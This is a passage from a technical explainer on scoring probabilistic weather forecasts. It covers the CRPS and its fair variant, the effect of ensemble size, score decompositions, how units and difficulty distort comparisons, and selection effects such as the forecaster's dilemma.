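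As with the MSE, the first part depends only on the outcomes, so no forecaster can reduce it. The second part is zero only if $F$ and $G$ are the same distribution, so the CRPS is strictly proper. When 18, 20, 22 and 24 °C are equally likely, the first part is 1.25 °C. The table compares four reports, each treated as a complete distribution.

| Members (°C) | Expected squared error (°C²) | Expected CRPS (°C) |
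|---|---|---|
| 18, 20, 22, 24 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 15, 19, 23, 27 | 5 | 1.75 |
| 21, 21, 21, 21 | 5 | 2 |
| 24, 24, 24, 24 | 14 | 3 |

The second row shows that a forecaster can't lower the CRPS simply by spreading the members out, even though the formula subtracts the distance between them. Spreading them out also increases their distance to the observation, and by more than it increases the subtracted term.

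Many forecasters issue a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ instead of an ensemble. Gneiting and Raftery give the score in closed form. With lower as better and $z = (y - \mu)/\sigma$, it is

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \sigma\left[z\,\big(2\Phi(z) - 1\big) + 2\varphi(z) - \frac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\right]$$

where $\varphi$ is the density and $\Phi$ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A normal forecast with the ensemble's mean of 21 °C and its standard deviation of 2.24 °C has a score of 0.70 °C when the observation is 22 °C, close to the ensemble's 0.75. Even an observation exactly at the mean costs $0.23\sigma$, because the forecaster was less than certain. Far from the mean the score grows by one degree per degree, so a 10 °C miss costs 8.7 °C here, where the squared error would be 100 °C².

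The expected score of an ideal normal forecast, meaning one whose mean and standard deviation are both right, follows from the distance form. A perfect forecast has $\mathbb E|X - y| = \mathbb E|X - X'|$, so its expected CRPS is half the average distance between two draws. The difference between two independent normal draws is normal with standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, and the average size of a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation $s$ is $s\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Therefore

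$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{CRPS}] = \tfrac12 \cdot \sqrt2\,\sigma \cdot \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\pi} \approx 0.56\,\sigma$$

For $\sigma$ = 2.24 °C, the expected CRPS is 1.26 °C. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the expected CRPS is 0.564 for the forecaster who knew the mean on each occasion and 0.798 for the one who relied on climatology, with a variance of 2.

The same reasoning gives the penalty for a wrong spread. If the mean is right but the forecaster states $\sigma_F$ when the truth is $\sigma_G$, the expected CRPS is $\big(\sqrt{2(\sigma_F^2 + \sigma_G^2)} - \sigma_F\big)/\sqrt\pi$. With a true standard deviation of 1, stating 0.5 raises the expected CRPS from 0.564 to 0.610, and stating 2 raises it to 0.656. These penalties are small for an error of a factor of two, and the over-confident forecast is penalized less. The Dawid–Sebastiani score penalizes the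 over-confident forecast more, with 2.61 for the narrow forecast and 1.64 for the wide one.

Gneiting and Raftery's study of 16,015 two-day forecasts of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest in the first half of 2000 shows this difference. The five-member ensemble was too narrow, since the RMSE of its mean was 3.30 millibars, 1.55 times its spread of 2.13. They replaced each ensemble by a normal distribution with the same mean and multiplied its standard deviation by a constant. The CRPS was best at a constant of 1.62, and the logarithmic score, which ranks normal forecasts exactly as the Dawid–Sebastiani score does, was best at 2.41. The likely reason is that five members sometimes lie close together by chance. An observation far outside them then receives a very large penalty under the logarithmic score but a penalty of only about its distance from them under the CRPS.

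Machete shows that the CRPS is strictly neutral in the sense that two forecasts have the same expected score if their cumulative distributions err by the same amounts in opposite directions. At the airport, one forecaster might give 18 and 24 °C a probability of 35% each and another 15% each, with both putting the rest on 20 and 22 °C. Both forecasts have an expected CRPS of 1.29 °C. Machete argues that the choice of score should depend on which error does more harm, and recommends the logarithmic score for droughts because water companies that underestimate the risk may run short of water.

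### Ensemble size and the fair CRPS

The 1.25 °C in the table belongs to an ensemble that contains each possible temperature exactly once, and random draws do worse. Suppose $M$ members come independently from the true distribution, and let $\Delta$ be the average distance between two draws. The observation is another such draw, so the first term of the CRPS has expected value $\Delta$. The double sum has $M^2$ terms, but $M$ of them compare a member with itself and are zero. The other $M(M-1)$ have expected value $\Delta$ each. This gives

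$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{CRPS}] = \Delta - \frac{M(M-1)}{2M^2}\,\Delta = \frac{\Delta}{2}\left(1 + \frac1M\right)$$

The ideal value is $\Delta/2$, and a perfect ensemble of $M$ members has an expected score $1 + 1/M$ times that, the same factor as under the MSE. At the airport, where $\Delta/2$ is 1.25 °C, the expected score is 2.5 °C with one member, 1.56 °C with four and 1.275 °C with fifty.

The fair CRPS removes the penalty by leaving the self-comparisons out of the average. It divides the double sum by $2M(M-1)$ instead of $2M^2$:

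$$\mathrm{CRPS}_{\text{fair}} = \frac1M \sum_{i=1}^{M} |x_i - y| - \frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} |x_i - x_j|$$

For the four members this is 2 − 40/24 = 0.33 °C, less than half the plain score. Ferro and colleagues worked out the correction for the CRPS in 2008, and Ferro (2014) generalized it, defining an ensemble score as fair if its expected value is best when the members are random draws from the true distribution. According to scoringrules, for independent draws from any distribution $F$, not just the true one, the plain CRPS exceeds the score of $F$ by $\mathbb E|x_1 - x_2|/(2M)$ on average, and the fair version removes exactly that amount. As with the MSE, multiplying by $M/(M+1)$ would be right only for a perfect ensemble.

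The excess grows with the distance between members, so tuning a small ensemble on the plain CRPS makes it too narrow. For normal distributions, the plain score is best when the ratio of stated to true standard deviation is $c/\sqrt{2 - c^2}$, where $c = 1 - 1/M$. This ratio is 0.63 for 4 members, 0.83 for 10 and 0.96 for 50. Under the fair CRPS, the best ratio is 1 for any ensemble of two or more members.

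The fair CRPS has its own weakness because it assumes that the members are independent draws. An ensemble that always contains 18, 20, 22 and 24 °C once each has an expected fair CRPS of 0.83 °C, below the 1.25 °C that a forecaster with the exact distribution can expect. An ensemble with two members at −100 and +100 °C has a fair CRPS of 100 − 100 = 0 °C every day, because the airport's temperature always falls between them. Nobody would issue such a forecast, but a computer that tunes an ensemble on the fair CRPS and can move the members in a coordinated way might end up with a similar one.

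Which version to use depends on what one wants to judge. The developers of scoringrules use the plain CRPS by default, on the ground that people who act on a forecast have only the members and not the distribution behind them. Cooper, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *Improved rainfall forecasts in daily use over East Africa*, also keep the plain score on purpose. They compare a 50-member ensemble from ECMWF with a neural network that turns it into 1,000 members on a desktop computer, and they want to know how good the forecasts are that a weather service can issue in time. A cheap way of producing more members is then a real advantage. (It is also a small one: a perfect ensemble of 50 pays 2% and a perfect ensemble of 1,000 pays 0.1%.)

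*Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (Lima, Koukoula and colleagues, 2026) uses the fair CRPS to compare a physical model of Swiss thunderstorms with a generative one. The physical model takes more computation to run, so the ensembles differ in size. The fair CRPS seems right for comparing the models themselves, because it removes the penalty for having a small ensemble. But its formula divides zero by zero for a single member, so for a single forecast the paper drops the second term and uses the absolute error. A single forecast therefore still receives the full penalty for ensemble size, which doubles the expected score of a perfect model, while the ensembles it is compared with receive no penalty.

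### Miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty

A high average CRPS can come from a wrong spread, a constant bias or weather that nobody could have predicted. Arnold and colleagues separate these by scoring two further sets of forecasts on the same cases. One is a recalibrated version of the method's own forecasts. The other is a single distribution for all cases, made from all the observations in the sample. If $\bar S$ is the method's average CRPS, $\bar S_{\text{cal}}$ that of the recalibrated forecasts and $\bar S_{\text{ref}}$ that of the single distribution, then

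$$\bar S = \underbrace{(\bar S - \bar S_{\text{cal}})}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{(\bar S_{\text{ref}} - \bar S_{\text{cal}})}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{\bar S_{\text{ref}}}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Miscalibration is what the method loses by stating the wrong probabilities. Discrimination is what it gains by telling one case from another, and it counts in the method's favour. Uncertainty depends only on the observations. The simulation by Gneiting and colleagues makes a clean example, here with a third forecaster who knows the mean each time but states a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1:

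| Forecaster | Expected CRPS | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the mean, right spread | 0.564 | 0 | 0.234 | 0.798 |
| Knows the mean, spread too wide | 0.656 | 0.092 | 0.234 | 0.798 |
| Climatology | 0.798 | 0 | 0 | 0.798 |

The second forecaster is less well calibrated than climatology but still scores better, because knowing the mean improves its score more than the wrong spread worsens it.

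Recalibration is the difficult step. Candille and Talagrand proposed in 2005 to group all cases with the same forecast and replace that forecast with the distribution of the observed outcomes. In practice hardly any two forecasts are identical, so each group contains one case, the "recalibrated" forecast is the observation itself with a score of zero, and the whole CRPS counts as miscalibration. Hersbach's earlier split (2000) avoids this by comparing, for each gap between neighbouring members, the share of members below the gap with how often the observation fell below it, averaged over all cases. It is practical and popular, but Arnold and colleagues object that it has little theory behind it and that its components can be negative, which makes no sense for a quantity such as discrimination.

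The method of Arnold and colleagues recalibrates the forecasts while preserving their order. If one forecast gives higher temperatures than another at every probability level, its recalibrated version must not give lower ones. This pools information across similar cases without the need to sort them into groups, and no component of the score can be negative. The method needs enough pairs of forecasts that can be ordered in this way. If most pairs of cumulative distributions cross, because one forecast is wide and the other narrow, it can pool little information. Arnold and colleagues discuss remedies for such data.

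### What the CRPS of a single variable misses

Rare values contribute little to an average CRPS, so a method can score well even if it gets them wrong. The neural network of Cooper and colleagues improved the CRPS over much of East Africa, but it underestimated how often more than about 80 mm of rain falls in a day, and did so by more than the uncorrected ECMWF forecasts. A further correction fixed the frequency of heavy rain but worsened the CRPS. Matheson and Winkler had already addressed such cases by allowing a weight on each threshold. A flood service could give more weight to thresholds above 80 mm, and the score would remain proper as long as the service fixed the weights in advance.

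The other gap is that the daily CRPS ignores how one day's value relates to the next, and no choice of weights fixes this. Suppose one ensemble member has a river flow of 100 cubic metres per second (m³/s) today and 300 tomorrow, and a second has 300 today and 100 tomorrow. Both contain a flood wave, but on different days. Swapping tomorrow's values gives one member with 100 on both days and another with 300 on both days. Each day still has the same two values, so the daily CRPS is unchanged. If the river actually carries 300 and then 100, the daily CRPS is 50 m³/s on both days for both ensembles. The sum of the two daily flows is 400 for both original members, which is correct and has a CRPS of 0. For the swapped members, the sums are 200 and 600, with a CRPS of 100 m³/s.

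ECMWF's guide shows the same effect with an eleven-member ensemble for a simulated ten-day flood. Each member of the original ensemble is a complete course of the flood, and the members differ mainly in when the peak comes. People often make the second ensemble without thinking about it. Its lowest member connects the lowest value of each day, the next connects the second lowest, and so on. Both ensembles have the same daily CRPS, which is between 15 and 45 m³/s depending on the day. For the total flow over the ten days, the CRPS is 127 m³/s for the original ensemble and 438 m³/s for the rearranged one.

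The remedy in ECMWF's guide is to calculate the quantity of interest, such as the total, for each member and for the observed river, and then compute the CRPS of that quantity. The energy score extends the CRPS to several values at once by replacing the distance between two numbers with the distance between two whole sequences, but according to ECMWF it needs much more data to be useful. Scoring the total is simpler, but the total is a new variable with its own scores. The mean daily flow is the total divided by ten, so the CRPS of each ensemble is also a tenth of its value for the total, at 12.7 and 43.8 m³/s, although the forecasts are the same.

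## How the scale of a variable sets the size of its score

Converting a variable to another unit multiplies every distance by the same factor, as turning the river's ten-day total into a daily mean does. The size of a score therefore depends partly on whether somebody chose metres or centimetres. Some quantities are also harder to predict than others and give higher scores even to the best possible method, so using one unit for everything doesn't make the scores comparable.

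### Stretching and shifting a variable

Most changes of unit multiply a variable by a positive number $c$, and some also add a constant $a$. To go from °C to °F, for example, one multiplies by 1.8 and adds 32. After the conversion, the distance between a member $x$ and the observation $y$ is

$$|(cx + a) - (cy + a)| = c\,|x - y|$$

The constant cancels and the factor remains. Both terms in the distance form of the CRPS grow by the factor $c$, so the score does too. The ensemble mean converts in the same way as the members, and its squared error becomes

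$$\big((c\bar x + a) - (cy + a)\big)^2 = c^2\,(\bar x - y)^2$$

In °F, the four members at the airport are 64.4, 68, 71.6 and 75.2, and the observation is 71.6. The CRPS is 1.35 °F instead of 0.75 °C, and the squared error is 3.24 °F² instead of 1 °C². Both scores are the same in kelvin as in Celsius, because the conversion only adds 273.15 to each temperature.

The integral form of the CRPS shows where its unit comes from. At each threshold, the score contains a squared gap between two probabilities, which has no unit. The integral multiplies these gaps by widths along the temperature axis, and the widths are in °C. A change of unit stretches the axis and leaves the heights alone. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017), which documents an R package, uses this to save work. The package needs a formula only for the standard version of a distribution $F$, and gets the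 score for any mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ from

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F_{\mu,\sigma}, y) = \sigma\,\mathrm{CRPS}\Big(F, \frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}\Big)$$

A score is homogeneous of order $b$ if multiplying the variable by $c$ multiplies the score by $c^b$. The CRPS has order one and the MSE order two. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) gets the power wrong for the CRPS. It gives $H^2/6$ as the score expected by an expert who thinks that all values between 0 and $H$ are equally likely, and concludes that switching from metres to centimetres raises the score by a factor of 10,000. The expected CRPS is half the average distance between two draws. That distance is $H/3$, so the expected CRPS is $H/6$ and the factor is 100.

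Homogeneity is useful for comparing methods on a single variable, because changing the unit doesn't change their ranking. Waghmare and Ziegel give the example of wind speed in km/h or knots. If method A has a CRPS of 3.7 km/h and method B has 5.6 km/h, their scores in knots are 2.0 and 3.0, and A's is still lower. Gneiting's *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) adopts homogeneity for scores of single-valued forecasts, and notes that Efron and Patton had argued for it earlier.

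This protection covers only changes of unit that multiply by a constant and add a constant. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) compares two forecasts of wind speed under the CRPS. Forecast A scores better if the observed speed is below 11.5, and B scores better above that. The paper then scores the same forecasts on the cube of the speed, which determines the power available to a wind turbine. The forecasts contain the same information, but the threshold moves to a cube of 1,700, or a speed of about 11.9. If the observed speed is between 11.5 and 11.9, B scores better on the speed but A scores better on its cube.

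Waghmare and Ziegel prove that choosing another score of the same type does not remove the dependence on the unit. They consider kernel scores, which have the same structure as the CRPS but may use another measure of distance, and which are unaffected by adding a constant to the variable. A homogeneous score in this family must have an order above 0 and at most 2, so none can be independent of the unit, which would require order 0. At order 1 the CRPS is the only possibility, apart from a constant factor, and at order 2 the score depends only on the forecast's mean. Some kernel scores are not homogeneous, such as those that measure distance with a bell curve of fixed width. With these, a change of unit can even reverse the ranking of two methods unless one converts the width too.

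The first term of the Dawid–Sebastiani score, the squared error divided by the stated variance, has no unit. The second term is the logarithm of the variance, so a change of unit that multiplies the values by $c$ adds $2\log c$ to the score. In °F, the airport's score is 2.99 instead of 1.81. The honest ensemble is still better than the stretched one by 1.24, because both scores rise by the same amount. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local Scale Invariance and Robustness of Proper Scoring Rules*, credit Nolde and Ziegel (2016), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, with the observation that this constant shift doesn't affect the choice between methods, since only the difference between their scores matters.

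### Temperature against pressure

Suppose one forecaster predicts temperature and another predicts air pressure. Both issue normal distributions whose mean and standard deviation are exactly right, so neither could do better. The standard deviation is 2 °C for temperature and 5 hPa (hectopascals) for pressure. The expected CRPS is about 0.56 times the standard deviation, or 1.13 °C for temperature and 2.82 hPa for pressure. The temperature forecast seems better because its score is the lower number, but converting the pressure to kilopascals changes the pressure score to 0.28 and reverses the order.

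| Variable and unit | Standard deviation | Expected CRPS | Expected MSE | Expected Dawid–Sebastiani score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, °C | 2 | 1.13 | 4 | 2.39 |
| Temperature, °F | 3.6 | 2.03 | 12.96 | 3.56 |
| Pressure, hPa | 5 | 2.82 | 25 | 4.22 |
| Pressure, kPa | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.25 | −0.39 |
| Pressure, Pa | 500 | 282 | 250,000 | 13.43 |

With pressure in kPa, the pressure forecast has a lower value than the temperature forecast under all three scores, and in Pa it has by far the highest. Each variable's forecast is the same in every row. The reversal is larger under MSE because MSE squares the conversion factor. The pressure MSE is 6.25 times the temperature MSE in hPa but one-sixteenth of it in kPa.

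Pressure has the lower CRPS in any unit larger than 2.5 hPa, and weather services use units both larger and smaller than that. American forecasts often give pressure in inches of mercury, and an inch is about 34 hPa. If a European forecaster reports an expected CRPS of 2.82 hPa, an American with the same forecast reports 0.08 inches.

### Which comparisons are meaningful

Measurement theory, which studies how numbers represent things, has a test for such comparisons. The psychologist S. S. Stevens started from the fact that inches and centimetres are equally legitimate. According to David Hand's *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), he concluded that researchers should use only statistics that are the same in every legitimate unit. *Basic Measurement Theory*, a chapter by Patrick Suppes and Joseph Zinnes, applies the test to statements rather than statistics. A numerical statement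 is meaningful if no permissible change of unit changes whether it is true.

Their example is the statement that today's maximum temperature is 1.10 times yesterday's. If the two temperatures are 110 and 100 °F, this is true. In Celsius they are 43.3 and 37.8, and the ratio is 1.15, so the statement is false. It is therefore not meaningful without a unit. The statement that January was warmer on average than February is meaningful, because converting the units doesn't change which average is higher.

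Suppes and Zinnes also look at statements about two quantities with separate units, such as the claim that everybody's weight and height add up to the same number. Someone can change kilograms to pounds and leave the centimetres alone, which breaks the claim. The comparison of temperature with pressure fails for the same reason. Write $k$ for the factor that converts the temperature and $m$ for the factor that converts the pressure. The claim that temperature has the lower CRPS is then

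$$k \times 1.13 < m \times 2.82$$

This is true for $k = m = 1$ and false for $k = 1$, $m = 0.1$. By contrast, the claim that method A has a lower CRPS than method B for temperature is meaningful, because $k$ appears on both sides. So is the claim that A's CRPS is 20% lower than B's.

Improvements in a score can't be compared across variables either. Suppose a new model lowers the CRPS by 0.2 °C for temperature and by 0.3 hPa for pressure. The pressure forecast did not necessarily improve more, because 0.3 hPa is also 0.03 kPa. Even for a single variable, the MSE can't be compared with the CRPS, because every score except zero changes with the unit, and the two change by different factors. The airport's expected MSE is 5 °C² and its expected CRPS is 1.25 °C, but in a unit of ten degrees they would be 0.05 and 0.125, so the MSE would be the smaller number.

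Dzhafarov's *Empirical Meaningfulness, Measurement-Dependent Constants, and Dimensional Analysis* objects to ruling out statements in this way. Any unambiguous statement that fails the test can pass it once reworded to spell out the constants that depend on the unit. For example, it is true that the temperature forecast's CRPS in °C is a smaller number than the pressure forecast's CRPS in hPa, and no later change of unit can make that false. But the reworded statement is partly about °C and hPa, and someone asking which variable has the better forecast doesn't want to know about those units. Suppes and Zinnes make a similar point about the ratio of two temperatures. A statement that names the Fahrenheit scale is clearly true or false, but it describes the weather relative to an arbitrary choice of unit.

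### Two sites with the same unit

A comparison can pass this test and still fail to show which forecast is better. Suppes and Zinnes note in a footnote that one can see their condition as necessary but not sufficient. For example, two forecasters might both predict noon temperature in °C, one on a tropical island and the other in a continental city. The temperature varies around its long-run average with a standard deviation of 1 °C on the island and 5 °C in the city. The island forecaster uses climatology. The city forecaster has a good model that removes 80% of the variance, leaving 5 of the original 25 °C², and states the remaining uncertainty correctly.

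| Site | Method | Remaining standard deviation (°C) | Expected CRPS (°C) | Expected MSE (°C²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Island | Climatology | 1 | 0.56 | 1 |
| City | Model that removes 80% of the variance | 2.24 | 1.26 | 5 |
| City | Climatology | 5 | 2.82 | 25 |

The island's forecaster could be replaced by a table of past temperatures, yet its CRPS is less than half that of the city's forecaster. The island's score is still lower in °F, at 1.02 °F against 2.27 °F. To match it, the city's model would have to remove 96% of the variance, leaving only 1 °C².

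The same thing happens with river flow. A large river may vary by thousands of cubic metres per second and a brook by less than one, so a poor forecast for the brook will usually have a lower score than a good forecast for the river.

### Quality and difficulty in one number

Like the expected MSE and the expected CRPS, the expected score of any proper scoring rule splits into two parts. If the outcomes follow $G$ and the method reports $F$, then

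$$S(F, G) = \underbrace{S(G, G)}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{S(F, G) - S(G, G)}_{\text{loss from a wrong forecast}}$$

Waghmare and Ziegel call the two parts the entropy and the divergence. The entropy is a property of the variable, and the divergence reflects the quality of the method. Within one set of cases, the entropy is the same for every method, so it cancels when we subtract one method's expected score from another's, but it doesn't cancel when the scores are for different variables.

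An expected MSE of 5 °C² can therefore come from very different forecasts. A perfect forecast gets this score when the outcome has a variance of 5 °C², and so does a forecast that is 2 °C too warm when the variance is only 1 °C². Only the second forecaster can improve, by subtracting 2 °C from every forecast, which would lower the expected score by 80%.

Subtracting each variable's difficulty from its score would not make scores comparable, because the loss from a wrong forecast also depends on the variable's unit and scale. For example, a normal forecast with the correct mean but twice the true standard deviation has an expected CRPS about $0.09\sigma$ higher than the ideal forecast. That is 0.18 °C for the temperature forecast above and 0.46 hPa, or 0.046 kPa, for the pressure forecast, although both forecasters made the same mistake. Bolin and Wallin prove more generally that if a forecast's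 mean or spread is wrong by a small, fixed fraction of the true spread, the loss grows in proportion to $\sigma$ under the CRPS and to $\sigma^2$ under the MSE.

In practice nobody can subtract the difficulty, because the true distribution $G$ is unknown and each case produces only one observation. One can calculate the uncertainty term in the decomposition by Arnold and colleagues, which is the score of a single distribution made from all the observations. This term measures how much the variable varies. They describe it as the inherent difficulty of the prediction problem, but a variable can vary a lot and still be easy to predict.

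Suppose the water level in a harbour has a standard deviation of 1.5 m because of the tides, and tide tables predict it with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The level of a lake has a standard deviation of 0.2 m, due entirely to unpredictable storms. If all of these distributions are normal, the uncertainty term of the CRPS is 0.85 m for the harbour and 0.11 m for the lake, while the best achievable CRPS is 0.06 m for the harbour and 0.11 m for the lake. The harbour's level varies more than seven times as much as the lake's, but it is easier to forecast.

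Nane and Cooke found evidence that the choice of variable can matter more than the choice of forecaster. They used 49 studies in which 526 experts gave probability distributions for quantities from their own fields whose true values the researchers knew. For each answer, they calculated the percentile of the expert's distribution at which the true value fell. Percentiles have no unit, so differences in scale can't explain the result. In a study of ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 quantities, differences between the quantities accounted for 55% of the variance in these percentiles and differences between the experts for less than 2%. The true value fell on average at the 11th percentile for one quantity and at the 94th for another, so the experts tended to overestimate the first and underestimate the second.

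These figures are not scores, and a true value at the 5th percentile is as surprising as one at the 95th. Still, if most experts err on the same questions, an expert's score on one question depends more on the question than on the expert. Nane and Cooke also point out that because the CRPS depends on scale, it is difficult to add up an expert's results over several variables.

### Lead times, seasons and regions

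The difficulty of forecasting a single variable also depends on how far ahead the forecast is. Suppose the city's temperature varies around its normal value with a standard deviation of 5 °C, and each day's departure from normal is 0.8 times the previous day's plus a normally distributed random shock. The best possible forecast $h$ days ahead then has a variance of $25\,(1 - 0.8^{2h})$ °C².

| Days ahead | Variance of the best forecast (°C²) | Expected CRPS (°C) |
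|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.69 |
| 3 | 18.4 | 2.42 |
| 7 | 23.9 | 2.76 |
| No limit (climatology) | 25 | 2.82 |

The forecaster in the table is perfect at every lead time, yet its expected CRPS rises by 63% between the first day and the seventh. A much worse method can get a lower score than the best possible seven-day forecast by forecasting only one day ahead. Predicting with no uncertainty that tomorrow's temperature will equal today's gives errors with a variance of 10 °C² and an expected CRPS of 2.52 °C, compared with 2.76 °C for the seven-day forecast.

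Seasons can have an equally large effect. In many places the temperature changes less from day to day in summer than in winter. If the shocks are half as large in summer, every distance in the example halves, and so does every CRPS. The best seven-day forecast in summer would then have an expected CRPS of 1.38 °C, lower than the 1.69 °C of the best one-day forecast in winter. A model's score may therefore fall between January and July even if the model has not improved.

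Comparing CRPS across regions can favor a forecaster who never predicts rain. Suppose that in a desert 10 mm of rain falls on one day in a hundred and the other days are dry. A forecaster who says "no rain" every day gets an average CRPS of 0.1 mm. In a wet region, 10 mm falls on half of all days, and a forecaster can tell which days have a 90% chance of rain and which have a 10% chance. These probabilities are correct, yet the expected CRPS is 10 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.9 mm. The desert forecaster's score is nine times better, despite missing every rainy day.

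### Probabilities of events

For a yes-or-no event, the forecast is a probability and the outcome is 0 or 1, so the Brier score has no unit. A temperature above 21 °C is the same event as one above 69.8 °F, and it has the same probability. *Context is Key* (2024), which introduces a forecasting benchmark, lists the Brier score as unchanged by adding a constant to the variable or multiplying the variable by a constant, and the CRPS as unchanged only by adding. Comparisons of Brier scores across events therefore don't depend on the choice of units, as measurement theory requires, but some events are still harder to forecast than others.

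If an event has a true probability $p$ and the forecaster says $q$, the expected Brier score is $(q - p)^2 + p(1 - p)$. The same formula applies at each threshold of the CRPS. The second term is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0099 for an event with a probability of 1%. In the desert, a forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain every day overstates the risk by a factor of ten, and has an expected Brier score of 0.0081 + 0.0099 = 0.018. The forecaster in the wet region, who always gives the true probability, has an expected score of 0.09, five times as high.

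The decomposition into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty also works for the Brier score. If the event happens in a share $r$ of all cases, the uncertainty is $r(1 - r)$, which is 0.0099 for rain in the desert and 0.25 in the wet region. The forecaster in the wet region has no miscalibration and a discrimination of 0.16, so the Brier score is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), like Arnold and colleagues, interprets the uncertainty as the inherent difficulty of the problem, but two problems with the same uncertainty need not be equally hard.

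In an example by Nane and Cooke, two experts each issue 1,000 rain forecasts, 100 at each of ten probabilities from 5% to 95%. For the first expert, it rains exactly as often as the forecasts state. For the second, it rains on 1 day in 100 when the forecast was below 50%, and on 99 days in 100 when it was above. The first expert has a Brier score of 0.168 and the second 0.088. Nane and Cooke use a version of the score that gives twice these values. They object that the score favours the expert whose probabilities are badly wrong.

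Whether the objection holds depends on which days the experts forecast. If they forecast the same 1,000 days, the lower score seems fair, because the second expert separated wet days from dry ones almost perfectly and was only too cautious in stating the probabilities. If they worked in different towns, we can't tell from the scores who is better. It rained on half the days in both towns, so the uncertainty is 0.25 in each, but rain may have been much easier to predict in the second town.

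People who choose their own questions can take advantage of this. Waghmare and Ziegel mention Good Judgment Open, a website where members of the public forecast events and receive Brier scores. If such a site ranked members by their plain average score, someone who answered only questions with nearly certain outcomes would rank above an equally good forecaster who also answered difficult ones.

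## Comparing methods on a single variable

When two methods forecast the same variable on the same occasions, the difficulty $S(G, G)$ is the same for both, so the difference between their expected scores depends only on their losses from wrong forecasts. Suppose the noon temperature at the airport has a mean of 21 °C and a variance of 5 °C². Method A always forecasts 21.5 °C and method B always forecasts 22 °C. Their expected MSEs are 5.25 °C² and 6 °C². The difference of 0.75 °C² is B's loss of 1 °C² minus A's loss of 0.25 °C².

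A's MSE is 12.5% lower than B's in any unit, but both MSEs include the unavoidable 5 °C², which does not cancel in the ratio. A's avoidable loss is 75% lower than B's. The percentage also depends on the score, since A's RMSE is only 6.5% lower. A claim that one method is "ten percent better" therefore means little unless it names the score.

Scoring both methods on the same days removes much of the luck as well. If the outcome is $y$ and the forecasts are $a$ and $b$, the terms in $y^2$ cancel:

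$$(b - y)^2 - (a - y)^2 = (b - a)(a + b - 2y)$$

Waghmare and Ziegel state the general rule that adding a term that depends only on the observation does not affect a comparison. If the temperatures are normally distributed, the daily squared errors of A and B have standard deviations of 7.4 and 8.4 °C², but the daily difference between them has a standard deviation of only 2.24 °C². We therefore need about 36 independent days for the expected advantage of 0.75 °C² to be twice its standard error. If A and B were scored on different days, each would need about 890.

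### The same definition and unit

Two services can publish scores for "daily temperature" when one means the noon value and the other means the 24-hour average. The average usually varies less and is easier to forecast, so the second service can have a lower score without forecasting any better.

A variable's name can also be misleading about the units of its score. *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* (Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) plots the CRPS for the height of the 500 hPa pressure level in m²/s². That is the unit of geopotential, which is height multiplied by the strength of gravity, about 9.8 m/s², so the scores are nearly ten times as large as they would be in metres.

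### The same cases

Missing forecasts distort a method's average score if they fall on unusually hard or easy days. Suppose that 80 of 100 days are calm and 20 are stormy. Method A has an average CRPS of 1 °C on calm days and 4 °C on stormy ones. Method B is worse on both, with 1.2 °C and 5 °C, but it has no forecasts for 15 of the stormy days because its computer failed. Averaged over the days each method forecast, A scores 1.6 °C and B about 1.42 °C, so B appears better.

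| Days in the average | A (°C) | B (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Every forecast issued (100 for A, 85 for B) | 1.60 | 1.42 |
| The 85 days with both forecasts | 1.18 | 1.42 |
| All 100 days, B's gaps filled with climatology | 1.60 | 2.41 |

The simplest fix is to compare each pair of methods only on the cases that both forecast. This restores the right order here, but it drops most of the storms and ignores that B failed when people needed it. Filling the gaps with a reference forecast, which I have assumed to score 8 °C on stormy days, counts those failures. The organisers have to announce the reference forecast beforehand, or a forecaster could skip a difficult day after seeing how the reference compares.

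Pairwise comparison of three methods can also produce a cycle. Suppose the only days that both A and B forecast are in winter, and A scores better on them. B and C overlap only on some spring days, on which B scores better, and C and A overlap only on some summer days, on which C scores better. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Comparing the methods only on days that all three forecast would avoid this, but there are no such days in this example.

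Scoring every method on the same cases is not enough if the cases were chosen by their outcome. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated observations as the sum of a predictable part with variance 1/3 and an unpredictable part with variance 2/3. One forecaster knew the predictable part and reported the correct distribution. Another used climatology. A third, the "extremist", also knew the predictable part but added 2.5 to every forecast. They scored all three on every case, and then only on cases with observations above 1.64, the top 5%.

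| Forecaster | MSE, all cases | MSE, top 5% | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the predictable part | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Climatology | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist is by far the worst overall and the best on the extreme cases. Similarly, an economist who predicts a crash every year will have predicted every crash that happens. Scoring only the cases with high observations makes a proper score improper. A forecaster who knew that only observations above 1.64 counted would do best by reporting the true distribution with everything below 1.64 removed, which amounts to forecasting an extreme event with certainty.

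Selecting cases by something known in advance, such as the season or the forecast itself, does not create this incentive. Someone who cares mainly about extremes can instead keep all the cases and weight the thresholds in the CRPS. With all the weight above 1.64, Lerch and colleagues got 0.018 for the well-informed forecaster, 0.019 for climatology and 0.575 for the extremist. The forecasters are again ranked correctly, although the first two scores are very close because both forecasters usually give values above 1.64 a low probability.

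### The same observations as truth

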